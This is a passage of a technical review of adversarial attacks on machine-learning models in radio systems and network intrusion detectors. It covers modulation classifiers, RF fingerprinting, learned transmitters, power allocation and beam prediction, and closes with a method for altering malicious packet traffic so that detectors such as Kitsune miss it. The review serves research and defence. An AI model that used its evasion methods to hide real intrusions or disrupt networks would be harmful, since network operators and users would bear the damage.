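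Take two samples with channel gains of 1 and 0.1, a gradient of 1 on each, and a total transmitted energy of 1:

| Method | Transmitted | Received | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel inversion | (0.10, 0.995) | (0.10, 0.10) | 0.20 |
| Conjugate | (0.995, 0.10) | (0.995, 0.01) | 1.005 |

With inversion, the perturbation arrives in the intended shape but is so weak that it has a fifth of the effect. The conjugate method is the best possible to first order. To that order, the rise in loss is the projection of δ onto the vector with entries h*ⱼgⱼ, where the star marks the conjugate, so a perturbation of fixed length raises the loss most when it points along that vector.

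A third design minimises the squared difference between what arrives and the perturbation δ⁰ that would be best without a channel. Up to a scale and a sign, it transmits

$$\delta_j\propto\frac{h_j^{*}}{|h_j|^2+\lambda}\,\delta^{0}_j$$

where the power limit determines λ. With λ = 0 this is channel inversion, and with a very large λ it is the conjugate method.

In the simulations, the conjugate attack clearly beat inversion. An untargeted version did better still, probably because a targeted attack on an eleven-class classifier has only ten directions available. However, the conjugate and inversion attacks differ only if the channel changes within the window. Kim and colleagues let the fading vary from sample to sample, whereas real channels usually change more slowly. At a million samples a second, a window of 128 samples lasts about an eighth of a millisecond. If h is constant for that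 long, dividing by h and multiplying by its conjugate produce the same signal once both use the full power.

For an attacker who knows only how the channel varies statistically, Kim and colleagues drew many random channels from the distribution, computed an attack for each and combined the results by principal component analysis, as Sadeghi and Larsson did. They also tested an attacker who knows the channel exactly but has only 40 previously recorded signals instead of the one arriving. This attacker did better than the others with limited information, and at high PNRs beat targeted channel inversion, which uses both the exact channel and the exact signal. For these attacks, knowing the channel helped more than knowing the signal. Replacing the target classifier with a separately trained copy of the same design made little difference.

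### Several receivers and several antennas

In *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020), a perturbation designed for one receiver failed to fool a second receiver with a different channel. To mislead several receivers with one transmission, an attacker has to design the perturbation for all their channels together, and the paper includes a method for this. A defender could use this dependence on the channel by comparing the labels from receivers in different places, unless the attacker knows all the channels.

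More antennas give the attacker more paths to choose from. *Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Antennas Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) compared several ways to use them in simulation, with the same total power each time. Adding separate attackers with one antenna each did not help. They did not coordinate, and each aimed for its own wrong label. With two antennas on one device, giving more power to the stronger channel did about as well as a single antenna, and favouring the weaker channel did worse. The best method was to switch to the antenna with the strongest channel for each sample.

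This advantage again depends on fading that changes within the window. If the channels stay constant, the best antenna is the same for every sample, and in the simulations an attacker who kept to one well-chosen antenna did only slightly better than an attacker who had only one.

The comparison probably also understates what two antennas can achieve by transmitting at once. In the published algorithm, the antennas' shares of the amplitude add up to 1, so with two equally good channels, each antenna sends half the amplitude and therefore a quarter of the power. This leaves half the power budget unused. If each antenna used half the budget and the two signals arrived in phase, their combined amplitude would be √2 times that of a single antenna using the full budget, and the received power would double.

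### A perturbation transmitted in a real room

All of these attackers know exactly when the legitimate signal starts. In *Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) built an attack called RAFA that doesn't require this knowledge. They transmitted it from a software-defined radio, in which a computer generates the signals. The radio had one antenna and no link to the devices it attacked.

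The main target was FIRE, a model that predicts the channel from a base station to each phone so that the phones do not have to report it. A base station with several antennas needs to know these channels. FIRE's input is the channel in the opposite direction, which the base station can measure itself. The attacker transmits during this measurement so that FIRE receives a wrong channel.

RAFA models the perturbation vᵢ on subcarrier i as arriving in the form

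$$v_i\,e^{j\varphi}\,e^{-j2\pi f_i\Delta t}\,h^{\mathrm a}_i+g_i$$

where j is the imaginary unit. The random phase φ represents the mismatch between oscillators, and g is noise. A delay of Δt rotates each subcarrier by an amount that grows with its frequency fᵢ. The attacker cannot know φ or Δt, so the algorithm draws ten random combinations of phase, delay and noise, and adjusts a universal perturbation to raise the average loss over all of them.

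The attacker does have to know hᵃ. A radio path has the same channel in both directions, apart from differences in the hardware, and the base station regularly sends beacons that anyone can receive. The attacker measures the channel from these beacons and uses public documents to correct for the difference in transmit power. This requires no access to the base station, but the measurement has to stay valid while the attacker computes a perturbation. The computation took 13 seconds on average on an inexpensive graphics card, in a test where the attacker and the base station stood still. A moving attacker would probably need a much faster computation.

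Liu and colleagues tested RAFA in a 10-by-7-metre laboratory, using a commercial Wi-Fi router with four antennas as the base station. They moved the client through 16 positions and transmitted each kind of perturbation for 10 seconds at a time. They capped each element of the perturbation at 20% of the average amplitude of the legitimate channel estimates, or about 4% of their power. Without an attack, the predicted channel had an SNR of 17.8 dB on test data. RAFA reduced this by 4.1 dB on average and by more than 7 dB in the worst tenth of cases, while random noise reduced it by about 2 dB.

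The loss in spectral efficiency, the data rate per unit of bandwidth, gives a clearer view of what the channel does to an attack:

| Transmitted signal | Loss in spectral efficiency |
|---|---|
| RAFA | 26.9% |
| Universal perturbation without the channel model | 14.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 13.1% |

A universal perturbation computed in the usual way was hardly more effective than noise after travelling through the air. Most of RAFA's advantage came from using information about the channel. The comparison with noise is slightly uncertain because all three signals had the same limit on their largest element, which does not ensure equal power.

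RAFA beats noise, but by much less than the simulated attacks might suggest. The random phase may be one reason. The first-order gain averages to zero over all phases, so a perturbation that works at every phase has to rely on the curvature of the loss, which also helps random noise. The attacker also has only one antenna, so it chooses one number per subcarrier. Each of the base station's four antennas receives a fixed multiple of that number, so the attacker cannot independently set what each one measures.

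Liu and colleagues also attacked DLoc, a model that locates a device indoors from Wi-Fi channels. The attack raised the model's median error of 1.04 metres by 71 centimetres, while noise raised it by 2 centimetres. They could not repeat the robot measurements DLoc depends on, so they trained the model on a public recording instead. The FIRE test is therefore the stronger evidence of what a transmitted perturbation can do.

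### Attacks on radio fingerprints

Every transmitter distorts its signal slightly because its components differ from their nominal values. A model can learn these distortions and use them as a fingerprint to authenticate cheap devices that lack strong cryptography. An attacker who misleads the model might make it reject a legitimate device or mistake one device for another.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, attacked this kind of model for LoRa, a low-power radio standard for sensors. They recorded ten transmitters over the air from two metres away in an office and trained a convolutional network and two kinds of recurrent network to tell them apart. All three were more than 92% accurate. They added the perturbations to the classifier's input by computer rather than transmitting them.

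That input is a spectrogram, a picture of the signal's strength over time and frequency, processed to remove the influence of the channel. At a PSR of −54 dB, an attacker with full knowledge of the convolutional network misled it on 96.2% of packets using PGD and 87.2% using the one-step FGSM. This PSR is a ratio of about four millionths, but it compares two spectrograms, not two radio waves, and a spectrogram does not change in proportion to the waveform. The attacker would still have to find a waveform that produces the right change after processing, and that waveform might need far more power.

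Impersonating a chosen device took a stronger perturbation than simply causing a misclassification. PGD made the convolutional network attribute 21.3% of packets to the chosen device at −30 dB, 71.6% at −25 dB and about 98.9% at −5 dB, where the perturbation has nearly a third of the signal's power.

Ma and colleagues used universal perturbations for their more practical tests. The success rate levelled off at 90% because a strong universal perturbation makes the classifier assign every packet to the same one of the ten devices, which is still correct for the packets that really come from that device. The classifier can therefore be useless even when the attack's success rate is only 90%.

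A universal perturbation usually still worked when the attacker guessed the wrong type of network, though the success rate fell to 49.4% in the worst combination. Perturbations computed from recordings made in August and September 2022 also worked about as well on packets from the following winter, so an attacker would not have to keep listening to the target.

The test also covered timing. A LoRa packet opens with eight identical chirps, signals whose frequency rises steadily. The simulated attacker needs the first two to detect the packet, then waits up to another millisecond before starting the perturbation. Each chirp lasts about one millisecond at the settings used, so the perturbation covers between five and six of the eight. This was more effective than transmitting continuously without alignment but less effective than covering all eight chirps, and more power made up most of that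 shortfall.

The final experiment combined these obstacles. The attacker trained a recurrent surrogate on one set of ten devices and attacked a convolutional network that identified ten others, with the delayed start. At a PSR of −18 dB, the perturbation misled the network on 81.7% of packets, compared with under 1% for noise. Not knowing the victim's model or owning its devices evidently hinders an attacker little. But the test did not send the perturbation through an attacker's channel, so it leaves out the phase rotation and fading that made an ordinary universal perturbation nearly useless against FIRE.

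Ma and colleagues describe two earlier fingerprinting studies. One used signals recorded through a wired setup, which avoids fading. The other included fading but was a simulation, and its victim model was only 61% accurate before any attack. Other researchers have used explanations to plant backdoors in fingerprinting models.

### Perturbing one's own signal

The phase problem disappears if the perturbation δ and the signal x come from the same transmitter. Both then pass through the same channel h, which rotates them together to give h(x + δ). The sender also knows exactly when the signal starts.

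*Over-The-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Wi-Fi Fingerprinting* (2023) presents FooLoc, an attack that misleads models that locate a device from its Wi-Fi channel. The access point estimates the channel by dividing the symbols it receives by the known symbols the device should have sent. If the device multiplies its symbol on one subcarrier by a factor w, the access point estimates hw instead of the true channel h. The perturbation therefore multiplies the channel estimate instead of adding to it, and the factor is the same at every antenna. The attack worked over the air, whether the attacker wanted any wrong location or a particular one.

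A sender can also use a perturbation to protect a transmission from eavesdroppers. An eavesdropper who wants to decode or selectively jam a signal usually has to identify its modulation first. In *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense*, Hameed, György and Gündüz (2019) perturb the transmitted signal so that the eavesdropper's classifier misidentifies the modulation. The intended receiver is unaware of the perturbation and decodes as usual, so the perturbation must be small enough for ordinary error correction to handle.

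They simulated eight modulation schemes over a channel that adds noise but has no fading. The perturbation, computed with PGD, had about 7% of the signal's energy. At an SNR of 20 dB, a convolutional classifier trained for that SNR identified the following shares of signals correctly:

| Modulation scheme | Without perturbation | With perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| GFSK (frequency) | 100% | 2% |
| CPFSK (frequency) | 100% | 96% |
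| BPSK (2 phases) | 100% | 76% |
| QPSK (4 phases) | 99.6% | 7% |
| 8-PSK (8 phases) | 98.6% | 1.7% |
| 4-PAM (4 amplitudes) | 100% | 9.6% |
| 16-QAM (amplitude and phase) | 48% | 38% |
| 64-QAM (amplitude and phase) | 53% | 38% |

The perturbation cuts the eavesdropper's average accuracy from 87% to 33%, but the eavesdropper still recognises nearly all CPFSK signals. Random noise of the same size hardly helps. A perturbation computed against a separately trained copy of the classifier also works, though less well at high SNRs, so the sender does not need the eavesdropper's actual model.

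How much a perturbation harms the intended receiver depends on how closely packed the signal's possible values are. The receiver misreads a 64-QAM symbol that moves by about 15% of the signal's typical amplitude, because it is then closer to a neighbouring value, whereas a BPSK symbol has to move by 100%. A perturbation with 7% of the signal's energy has about 26% of its amplitude, and the receiver's filter removes only part of it. In simulations against an eavesdropper trained at 10 dB, BPSK, QPSK, GFSK and CPFSK had no bit errors even with stronger perturbations, while the bit error rate rose severely for 64-QAM and somewhat less for 16-QAM. QPSK and GFSK therefore benefit most, since the perturbation hides them well and causes no bit errors. 64-QAM suffers the most errors, although the eavesdropper already struggled to tell it from 16-QAM.

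Hameed and colleagues reduced these bit errors in two ways. The first accounts for them when computing the perturbation. One version subtracts a penalty for bit errors from the quantity that PGD maximises, and another removes from each PGD step the part that would change the error rate. At SNRs of 12 dB and above, both versions hid the modulation about as well as the plain perturbation and caused far fewer errors, provided the penalty was large enough. However, 64-QAM still had more errors than it did without any perturbation.

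The second is stronger error correction. When half the transmitted bits carried data, rather than two thirds, the penalised version produced no bit errors in 64-QAM at SNRs of 16 dB or more. This change reduces the sender's data rate by a quarter.

The eavesdropper can also improve its classifier. One trained on signals at 21 noise levels, starting with the cleanest and gradually adding noisier ones, was much harder to mislead. It stayed more than 60% accurate even against an idealised perturbation whose designer knew the exact noise at the eavesdropper's receiver. The sender could lower this accuracy with a stronger perturbation, but only by accepting more bit errors or a lower data rate.

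## Attacks on models that encode signals or set transmit power

A modulation classifier is either right or wrong about a signal. Many other network models output quantities, such as the power to send to each user, and those outputs are always slightly off. Changing one of them by 1% usually achieves nothing, so the attacker has to decide what counts as damage and write it as a function of the output. If f is the model and D measures the damage, the attacker solves

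$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\; D\bigl(f(x+\delta)\bigr)$$

The gradient methods used against classifiers still work, with D in place of the cross-entropy. For a model that allocates power, D can be the total power, to push it past a limit, or minus the users' combined data rate, to worsen service. *Downlink Power Allocation in Massive MIMO via Deep Learning* (Manoj, Sadeghi and Larsson, 2022) describes an earlier attack that reduced the data rate of the worst-served user. An attacker who maximises total power doesn't need to know the correct allocation, whereas an untargeted attack on a classifier normally starts from the correct label.

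### Learned transmitters and receivers

In an ordinary radio link, engineers choose an error-correcting code and a modulation scheme, and the receiver reverses both. An end-to-end autoencoder uses two neural networks instead. The encoder turns a message into a short signal, a simulated channel adds noise, and the decoder outputs a probability for each possible message. Training adjusts both networks together until the decoder usually gives the highest probability to the message that the encoder received.

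Sadeghi and Larsson (2019), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks Against End-to-End Autoencoder Communication Systems*, attacked an autoencoder that sends 4 bits in 7 I/Q samples. Its decoder reads 14 numbers and chooses among 16 messages, so it is itself a classifier. But the attacker doesn't know which message is coming and therefore needs a universal perturbation p. The natural measure of damage is the block error rate (BLER), the share of messages that the decoder gets wrong:

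$$\max_{\lVert p\rVert_2^2\le P}\;\Pr_{s,\,n}\bigl[\,d\bigl(e(s)+n+p\bigr)\neq s\,\bigr]$$

Here e is the encoder, d the decoder, s a random message, n the noise and P the attacker's power limit. Each decoded block is either right or wrong, so the error count gives the attacker no useful gradient. Sadeghi and Larsson use the gradient of the cross-entropy instead and build the perturbation in ten rounds. Each round draws a random message and random noise. If the decoder still gets the message right, the algorithm adds a small extra perturbation that makes it fail. If the total perturbation exceeds the power limit, the algorithm scales it down.

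They also tested an attacker who knows neither the target network nor when a block starts. This attacker computes many perturbations on a surrogate autoencoder, shifts each one by a random amount, keeps those that still cause many errors, and takes their main common direction.

In simulations with noise but no fading, both versions of the attack raised the BLER more than Gaussian noise of equal power did, and the attack on the known network raised it by orders of magnitude. Sadeghi and Larsson then applied the transferred perturbation to a conventional link, which used BPSK and a Hamming code that adds three check bits to every four data bits. Without an attack, the two systems had roughly the same BLER. With a perturbation at a PSR of −6 dB, a quarter of the signal's power, the conventional link made fewer errors than the autoencoder, and the perturbation hurt it no more than noise did.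 *A Robust Adversarial Network-Based End-to-End Communications System With Strong Generalization Ability* (2021) also reports that a conventional link made fewer errors under attack than an autoencoder.

That comparison favours the Hamming code somewhat, because the attacker had designed the perturbation for an autoencoder. Still, the code tolerates any perturbation below a size that is easy to calculate. A BPSK block consists of seven values of +1 or −1, so its energy is 7. Any two valid blocks differ in at least three places, which puts them at least √(3 × 2²) ≈ 3.46 apart. A decoder that picks the nearest valid block cannot make an error unless the signal moves by at least half that distance, 1.73. A perturbation with a quarter of the signal's energy has a length of √(7/4) ≈ 1.32, so even the best-designed one cannot cause an error unless noise adds to it. This guarantee does not extend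 to a learned decoder, which may misjudge a signal that is close to the right one.

### Error rates in newer tests

Ho, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications*, search for the perturbation with an evolutionary algorithm. They keep a population of 100 candidates, some of which come from a gradient method, and score each by how many messages it corrupts. The algorithm combines and alters the best candidates for 250 generations.

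At a PSR of −2 dB and a moderate SNR, this attack produced a BLER of about 20% against a known autoencoder of the same size as Sadeghi and Larsson's, compared with 0.9% for Gaussian noise. Against a smaller autoencoder that sends 3 bits in 5 samples, at a PSR of −6 dB, the attack produced a BLER of about 0.1%, compared with about 0.001% for the noise.

The attacker uses a lot of power in these tests. At −2 dB, the perturbation has 63% of the signal's power, while modulation classifiers fail at a small fraction of that. The decoder's short input is probably one reason for the difference, because the advantage of a well-aimed perturbation over random noise grows with the number of input values. The maximum advantage in power is a factor of 256 against a typical modulation classifier but only 14 against this decoder.

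An attack does less damage when transferred to a different network. Ho and colleagues computed a perturbation on one autoencoder and tested it on four others at a PSR of −6 dB and an SNR of 4 dB per data bit. The BLER rose from about 2.5% to between 7.4% and 8.0% for three similar networks, and from 2.4% to 8.7% for a convolutional one. A 1,000-bit packet takes 250 of these four-bit blocks, so the convolutional decoder would get about 22 wrong instead of 6. Such a system would need further error correction even without an attacker, and the attack would increase that need.

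Attacks can most easily raise the error rate by "orders of magnitude" at high SNRs, where a link without an attacker makes almost no errors. In the black-box tests at 14 dB, perturbations from four surrogates produced a BLER of at most 0.05%. With ten surrogates, Ho and colleagues' method reached 1.4% and a version of Sadeghi and Larsson's reached 0.77%. At 4 dB, both methods reached about 12%. Training more surrogates therefore helped the attacker more than Ho and colleagues' newer search did.

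The search can overestimate the damage because it scores each candidate with one random noise sample per message, which favours candidates whose noise happened to help the attack. In one test, the top-scoring candidates appeared to corrupt 68% of messages during the search but only 24% with fresh noise. Ho and colleagues also simulated fading, timing errors and frequency errors. The attack still raised the BLER under all these conditions, though by less when the path loss was severe.

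### What "undetectable" means

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) claim in *Intelligent Disruption* that their attack on wireless autoencoders is undetectable. They simulate a transmitter with 16 antennas that sends 4-bit messages to four receivers over fading channels. Each of four attackers also has 16 antennas and targets one receiver. Some of each attacker's signal leaks to the other receivers, and the combined leakage could reveal the attack.

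The attackers use two learned models of their own. A neural network sets their transmit powers from the receivers' positions, so that each perturbation is strong at its target compared with the leakage and noise there. In the second model, a conditional generative adversarial network, a generator produces a perturbation suited to the current channel. The generator learns to fool a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish attacked signals from clean ones.

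Jiang and colleagues measure undetectability by the Euclidean distance between the received signal with the attack and without it. Their attack had the smallest distance of six methods. If the noise and the legitimate signal are the same in both cases, the difference is what the attackers added, so the distance measures the strength of the perturbation at the receiver. A weak perturbation is harder to notice, other things being equal, but a real receiver has no clean copy to compare with and would look for other signs, such as an unusual pattern or uncertain decoder output. They did not test the attack against a separate detector, so "fainter than five other attacks" would describe the result better than "undetectable".

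They report no block or bit error rates either. Their success rate is the share of messages that a receiver decodes wrongly while the attacker's power stays within its limit, and their attack had the highest rate of the six. This success rate is a lower bound on the block error rate under attack because it excludes errors made when the power was too high. It also includes messages that noise alone would have corrupted, so it does not isolate the damage caused by the attacks.

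The attackers have a lot of information, including the receivers' positions and estimates of the channels, and they transmit in step with the legitimate signal. Jiang and colleagues describe this as a worst case. The practical gain may be speed, since their generator produced perturbations in 0.57 seconds, while the slowest older method took almost an hour.

### Pushing a base station over its power limit

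A massive MIMO base station has many antennas and serves several users at once on the same frequencies. It has to divide limited power among the users, and more power for one means more interference for the others. Conventional software can calculate a good division, but it has to repeat the calculation as people move. A neural network can learn to imitate the results and produce an answer almost immediately.

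Manoj, Sadeghi and Larsson (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Power Allocation*, attacked public models that set transmit power. The simulated network has four cells, each 250 metres square, with five users and a 100-antenna base station that may transmit at most 500 milliwatts (mW). Each model takes the positions of all 20 users, given as 40 coordinates, and outputs the power for each of the five users in one cell. It also outputs a sixth number, which the designers added to help the model learn the limit on total power. Nothing in the model enforces that limit.

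The attacker shifts the reported positions slightly to make the total as large as possible:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_{k=1}^{5}\hat\rho_k(x+\delta),\qquad\text{success if}\quad\sum_{k=1}^{5}\hat\rho_k(x+\delta)>P_{\max}$$

Here ρ̂ₖ is the power the model allocates to user k. Each coordinate may change by at most ε metres, so a user appears to move by at most √2·ε metres. The one-step attack is FGSM with the total power as the loss.

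Suppose the model allocates 490 mW in total, and moving any one coordinate by a metre changes that total by 2 mW. With ε = 0.2, the attacker adds 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 mW through each of the 40 coordinates, or 16 mW in all, which raises the total to 506 mW. If the coordinates move by the same amount in random directions, most of the changes cancel and the total typically changes by only 0.4 × √40 ≈ 2.5 mW.

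Manoj and colleagues ran the attack on 500 sets of positions for which every model originally stayed within the limit. They tested a small network with about 7,000 parameters and a large one with about 202,000. They also compared two methods of precoding, which is how the base station combines its antennas to aim at each user. Maximal-ratio (MR) precoding makes the signal as strong as possible at the intended user, while M-MMSE precoding also limits interference, including in other cells. The last two columns give the share of results that exceeded the power limit:

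| Network and precoding | Largest shift per user | Random shifts | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, MR | 42 cm | 2% | 46% |
| Small, MR | 57 cm | 5% | 67% |
| Large, MR | 14 cm | 4% | 47% |
| Large, MR | 28 cm | 9% | 85% |
| Small, M-MMSE | 28 cm | 7% | 63% |
| Large, M-MMSE | 28 cm | 8% | 90% |

The large network, which its designers had built for greater accuracy, was easier to push over the limit. (The paper's abstract gives the highest rate as 86%, not 90%.)

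These are white-box results. When the attacker computed the shifts on the small network and applied them to the large one, success depended on the precoding. With MR and shifts of up to 57 centimetres, the best attack broke the limit in 59% of cases, compared with 22% for random shifts. With M-MMSE, PGD succeeded in 13% of cases and random shifts in 14%, so shifts computed on the small network gave no advantage over random ones. *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Power Allocation* (Millán Santos, Manoj and colleagues, 2021) computes universal perturbations, which do not require the attacker to know the users' positions, and reports success rates of up to 60% for white-box attacks and 40% for black-box attacks.

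Manoj and colleagues suggest that an attacker might change the positions by sending false satellite-navigation signals to the phones. That would require controlling the reported positions of 20 moving users to within centimetres. Changing the positions in the central unit that collects them seems much more practical, though it requires access to that unit.

Satellite positioning is normally off by up to a couple of metres, so Manoj and colleagues reason that nobody would notice an attacker shifting a position by half a metre. But if random shifts of about that size cause the model to break the power limit in 22% of cases, ordinary positioning errors would probably do so often too. An operator would need some way to enforce the limit even without an attack.

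### Enforcing the limit outside the model

The operator can add up the five powers before the base station uses them. If the total is too high, software can scale them all down by the same factor:

$$\rho_k=\hat\rho_k\cdot\min\!\left(1,\;\frac{P_{\max}}{\sum_i\hat\rho_i}\right)$$

The total can then never exceed the limit, so an attack that succeeded 90% of the time by the original measure now never succeeds by that measure. It can still cause harm by dividing the power badly. Suppose two users should get 300 and 200 mW. If the attack raises these to 360 and 240 mW, scaling restores the correct allocation. If it raises them to 400 and 200 mW, scaling gives 333 and 167 mW. When both signals are strong and interference is negligible, the first user gains log₂(333/300) ≈ 0.15 bits per second per hertz and the second loses log₂(200/167) ≈ 0.26. The network loses about 0.11 in total, which is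 far less serious than receiving an allocation it cannot carry out.

An attacker who knows about the check can choose a different D. Manoj and colleagues (2022) tested an attacker who makes the total power as small as possible, which roughly minimises the combined data rate. This allocation passes the check because its total power is well below the limit. With shifts of up to 71 centimetres, the attack reduced the median data rate of the small MR network by about a tenth, from over 50 to under 45 bits per second per hertz.

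Rescaling, which here means turning the power back up, recovered only part of the loss. Even that recovery may be overstated, because the published formula scales the powers to the total of the optimal allocation, which an operator relying on the model would not know. When Manoj and colleagues combined rescaling with adversarial training, the loss shrank to about 1 bit per second per hertz.

With a check outside the model, an attack therefore lowers throughput instead of breaking the constraint, which may make it harder to notice. An allocation of 600 mW from a base station limited to 500 mW is an obvious error that could trigger an alarm, but a network running 10% slower than it could may just seem busy.

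Checksums also help a learned receiver. If the sender adds one to each packet, the receiver can detect nearly all the packets that the decoder got wrong and request them again. The user then gets correct data, but more slowly, unless the attacker corrupts so many packets that nothing gets through.

### Choosing the wrong beam

At millimetre-wave frequencies (mmWave, roughly 30 to 300 GHz), signals fade quickly with distance, so base stations concentrate them into narrow beams. When a phone first connects, the base station must find a beam that reaches it. Trying every beam is slow, but a model can predict the best one from a few measurements. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based mmWave Beam Prediction* (2021) finds that adversarial perturbations can significantly worsen the model's choice of beam.

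*Adversarial Machine Learning Security Problems for 6G* (2021) attacks a beam prediction model that predicts a codeword, an entry in a list of beam settings. *The Adversarial Security Mitigations of mmWave Beamforming Prediction Models using Defensive Distillation* (2022) instead treats beam prediction as a regression problem with several outputs and finds the model vulnerable to FGSM, PGD and two other gradient attacks.

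Counting wrong beams is a poor measure of the damage. Neighbouring beams often overlap, so a phone may hardly notice if the base station picks the second-best one, while a beam in the opposite direction can cut it off. A better objective for the attacker is the received power that the wrong choice costs:

$$D=G(b^{*})-G\bigl(\hat b(x+\delta)\bigr)$$

where G(b) is the power that the phone receives on beam b, in decibels, b* is the best beam and b̂ is the model's choice.

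The base station can check a beam by using it. If the phone reports a weak signal, the base station can go back to trying every beam, and the attack wastes only the time the model was supposed to save. This works well against a beam that misses the phone completely, but a beam 3 dB worse than the best is harder to detect because the base station can't measure the best beam's strength without trying the others.

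## Evading intrusion detectors with traffic that still works

The model in an intrusion detector takes as input numbers that software computes from packets. Gradient methods show which numbers to change, but an intruder can change them only by altering the packets, which must still carry out the intrusion.

### From packets to flow features

The program CICFlowMeter converts traffic into features by grouping packets into connections, or flows, and computing statistics of their size, number and timing. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset of staged attacks and ordinary traffic, each flow has about 80 features. AfterImage, the feature extractor in a detector called Kitsune, instead updates its statistics with every packet and gives recent packets more weight. Software then usually rescales the features and discards some of them before the model classifies the traffic.

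Most learned detectors ignore packet contents because inspecting them is slow and encryption often makes it impossible, according to Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*. These detectors are designed to detect attacks that depend on volume or repetition, such as floods, scans and password guessing, and cannot detect an attack that consists of one malicious database query.

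Write t for the original packets, E for feature extraction and C for the probability of an attack that the model computes from the features. Feature-space and traffic-space attacks solve different problems:

$$\text{feature space:}\ \min_{\hat f}\,C(\hat f)\qquad\qquad \text{traffic space:}\ \min_{\hat t\in M(t)}\,C\bigl(E(\hat t)\bigr)$$

Here M(t) is the set of altered versions of t that still carry out the attack. An attacker can't solve the first problem and then work backwards to the packets, because E has no inverse. Many packet sequences give the same features, and some feature vectors correspond to no packets. E also has no useful derivative, since a packet count changes in whole steps.

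### A flow that cannot exist

A feature-space attack can produce a combination of features that no real flow has. For example, a flow of 10 packets and 5,000 bytes has a mean packet size of 500 bytes. If the gradient shows that a mean of 420 would look harmless, the attack can change the mean to 420 and leave the other features alone. But 10 packets with a mean of 420 bytes contain 4,200 bytes, not 5,000.

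An attacker who controls the packets can reach the same mean by adding 5 packets of 260 bytes. The flow then has 15 packets and 6,300 bytes, and 6,300/15 = 420. In general, k extra packets of s bytes each give a mean of 420 if

$$\frac{5000+ks}{10+k}=420,\qquad\text{or}\qquad k\,(420-s)=800$$

Four packets of 220 bytes or ten of 340 would work too. Each choice also changes other features. Suppose the original packets are all 500 bytes long and evenly spread over 2 seconds, and the extra ones fit in between:

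| Feature | Original flow | Mean edited directly | Five packets added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean packet size | 500 bytes | 420 bytes | 420 bytes |
| Number of packets | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Total size | 5,000 bytes | 5,000 bytes | 6,300 bytes |
| Smallest packet | 500 bytes | 500 bytes | 260 bytes |
| Packets per second | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Average gap | 0.22 s | 0.22 s | 0.14 s |

The changes in the last five rows are side effects, which can help the attacker or counteract the change in the mean, for instance if the model associates a high packet rate with floods. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) credits Pierazzi and colleagues with the formal account of such side effects, which explains why success rates in feature space overestimate what an attacker can achieve with real traffic.

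Under the same account, the attacker must be able to produce the altered object, which must also keep its original function, survive the detector's preprocessing and look plausible. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2023) describes many specific constraints on network traffic. A flag must be either 0 or 1, and some protocol numbers have no meaning. If a header gives the wrong length, the receiver discards the packet. If the number of packets is fixed, a flow cannot last longer while all the gaps between packets get shorter. Features of the return traffic depend on the victim's replies, which the attacker can influence only indirectly. The destination address must stay the same, or the attack will reach the wrong machine.

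Researchers have not always respected these constraints, even when they meant to. IDSGAN, an early attack that uses a generative adversarial network, reduced the accuracy of several detectors from about 70% to 1%. It was designed to preserve the features that make an attack work, but Alatwi and Morisset (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain*, point out that it altered two of them, so some of the traffic it describes may no longer be an attack.

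### Searching for packets that match a target

Han and colleagues designed an attack that alters packets without access to the detector's model or output. The attacker collects harmless traffic from a network under their control and records the malicious traffic they want to send. In the grey-box version, the attacker also knows which features the detector computes. In the black-box version, the attacker knows some or none of them and builds a substitute feature extractor from features that such detectors commonly use.

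The attack first finds a target in feature space. A generator takes the features of malicious traffic and outputs altered ones, while a discriminator, acting as the surrogate for the detector's model, learns to distinguish these from the features of harmless traffic. The generator's loss rises when the discriminator recognises its output and when the output is far from the original features. After training, the generator produces feature vectors that look harmless but are still close to the malicious ones.

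These targets need not correspond to real packets. The second stage looks for real packets whose features come as close as possible to a target f*:

$$\min_{\hat t\in M(t)}\;\bigl\lVert E'(\hat t)-f^{*}\bigr\rVert$$

where E′ is the attacker's own extractor. The attacker may change the timing of the original packets but may not delete or reorder them. The attacker may also insert packets that the victim will ignore, such as a request to open a connection that is already open, or a packet with a sequence number that the victim has already acknowledged.

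Han and colleagues run this search with particle swarm optimisation. Each particle is one candidate version of the traffic, written as a vector x of packet times and the number, timing and size of the inserted packets. In each round, every particle moves by a velocity v:

$$v\leftarrow\omega v+r_1c_1(b-x)+r_2c_2(g-x),\qquad x\leftarrow x+v$$

The first term continues the particle's previous movement. The other two pull the particle towards b, the best position it has found, and g, the best position any particle has found. The numbers ω, c₁ and c₂ set the strength of each term, and r₁ and r₂ are random. The algorithm rounds packet counts to whole numbers, rebuilds the packets and measures the distance again. Five rounds with ten particles were enough for most experiments.

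The larger of the two budgets that limit the changes allows one extra packet for every two original packets and lets the traffic take up to five times as long. Adding 5 packets to a flow of 10, as in the example above, would use all the extra packets this budget allows.

### Evasion rates

The main target was Kitsune, which uses a set of autoencoders. Here an autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce the features of normal traffic, so a large reproduction error suggests an attack. The following rates are the share of malicious traffic that Kitsune detected before the changes and missed afterwards, with the larger budget:

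| Malicious traffic | Attacker knows the features | Attacker does not know them |
|---|---|---|
| Scan by the Mirai botnet | 99% | 83% |
| Fuzzing (sending malformed inputs) | 99% | 83% |
| Port scan | 98% | 36% |
| Flood using a device-discovery protocol | 79% | 53% |
| Password guessing | 72% | 50% |
| Distributed flood | 56% | 33% |

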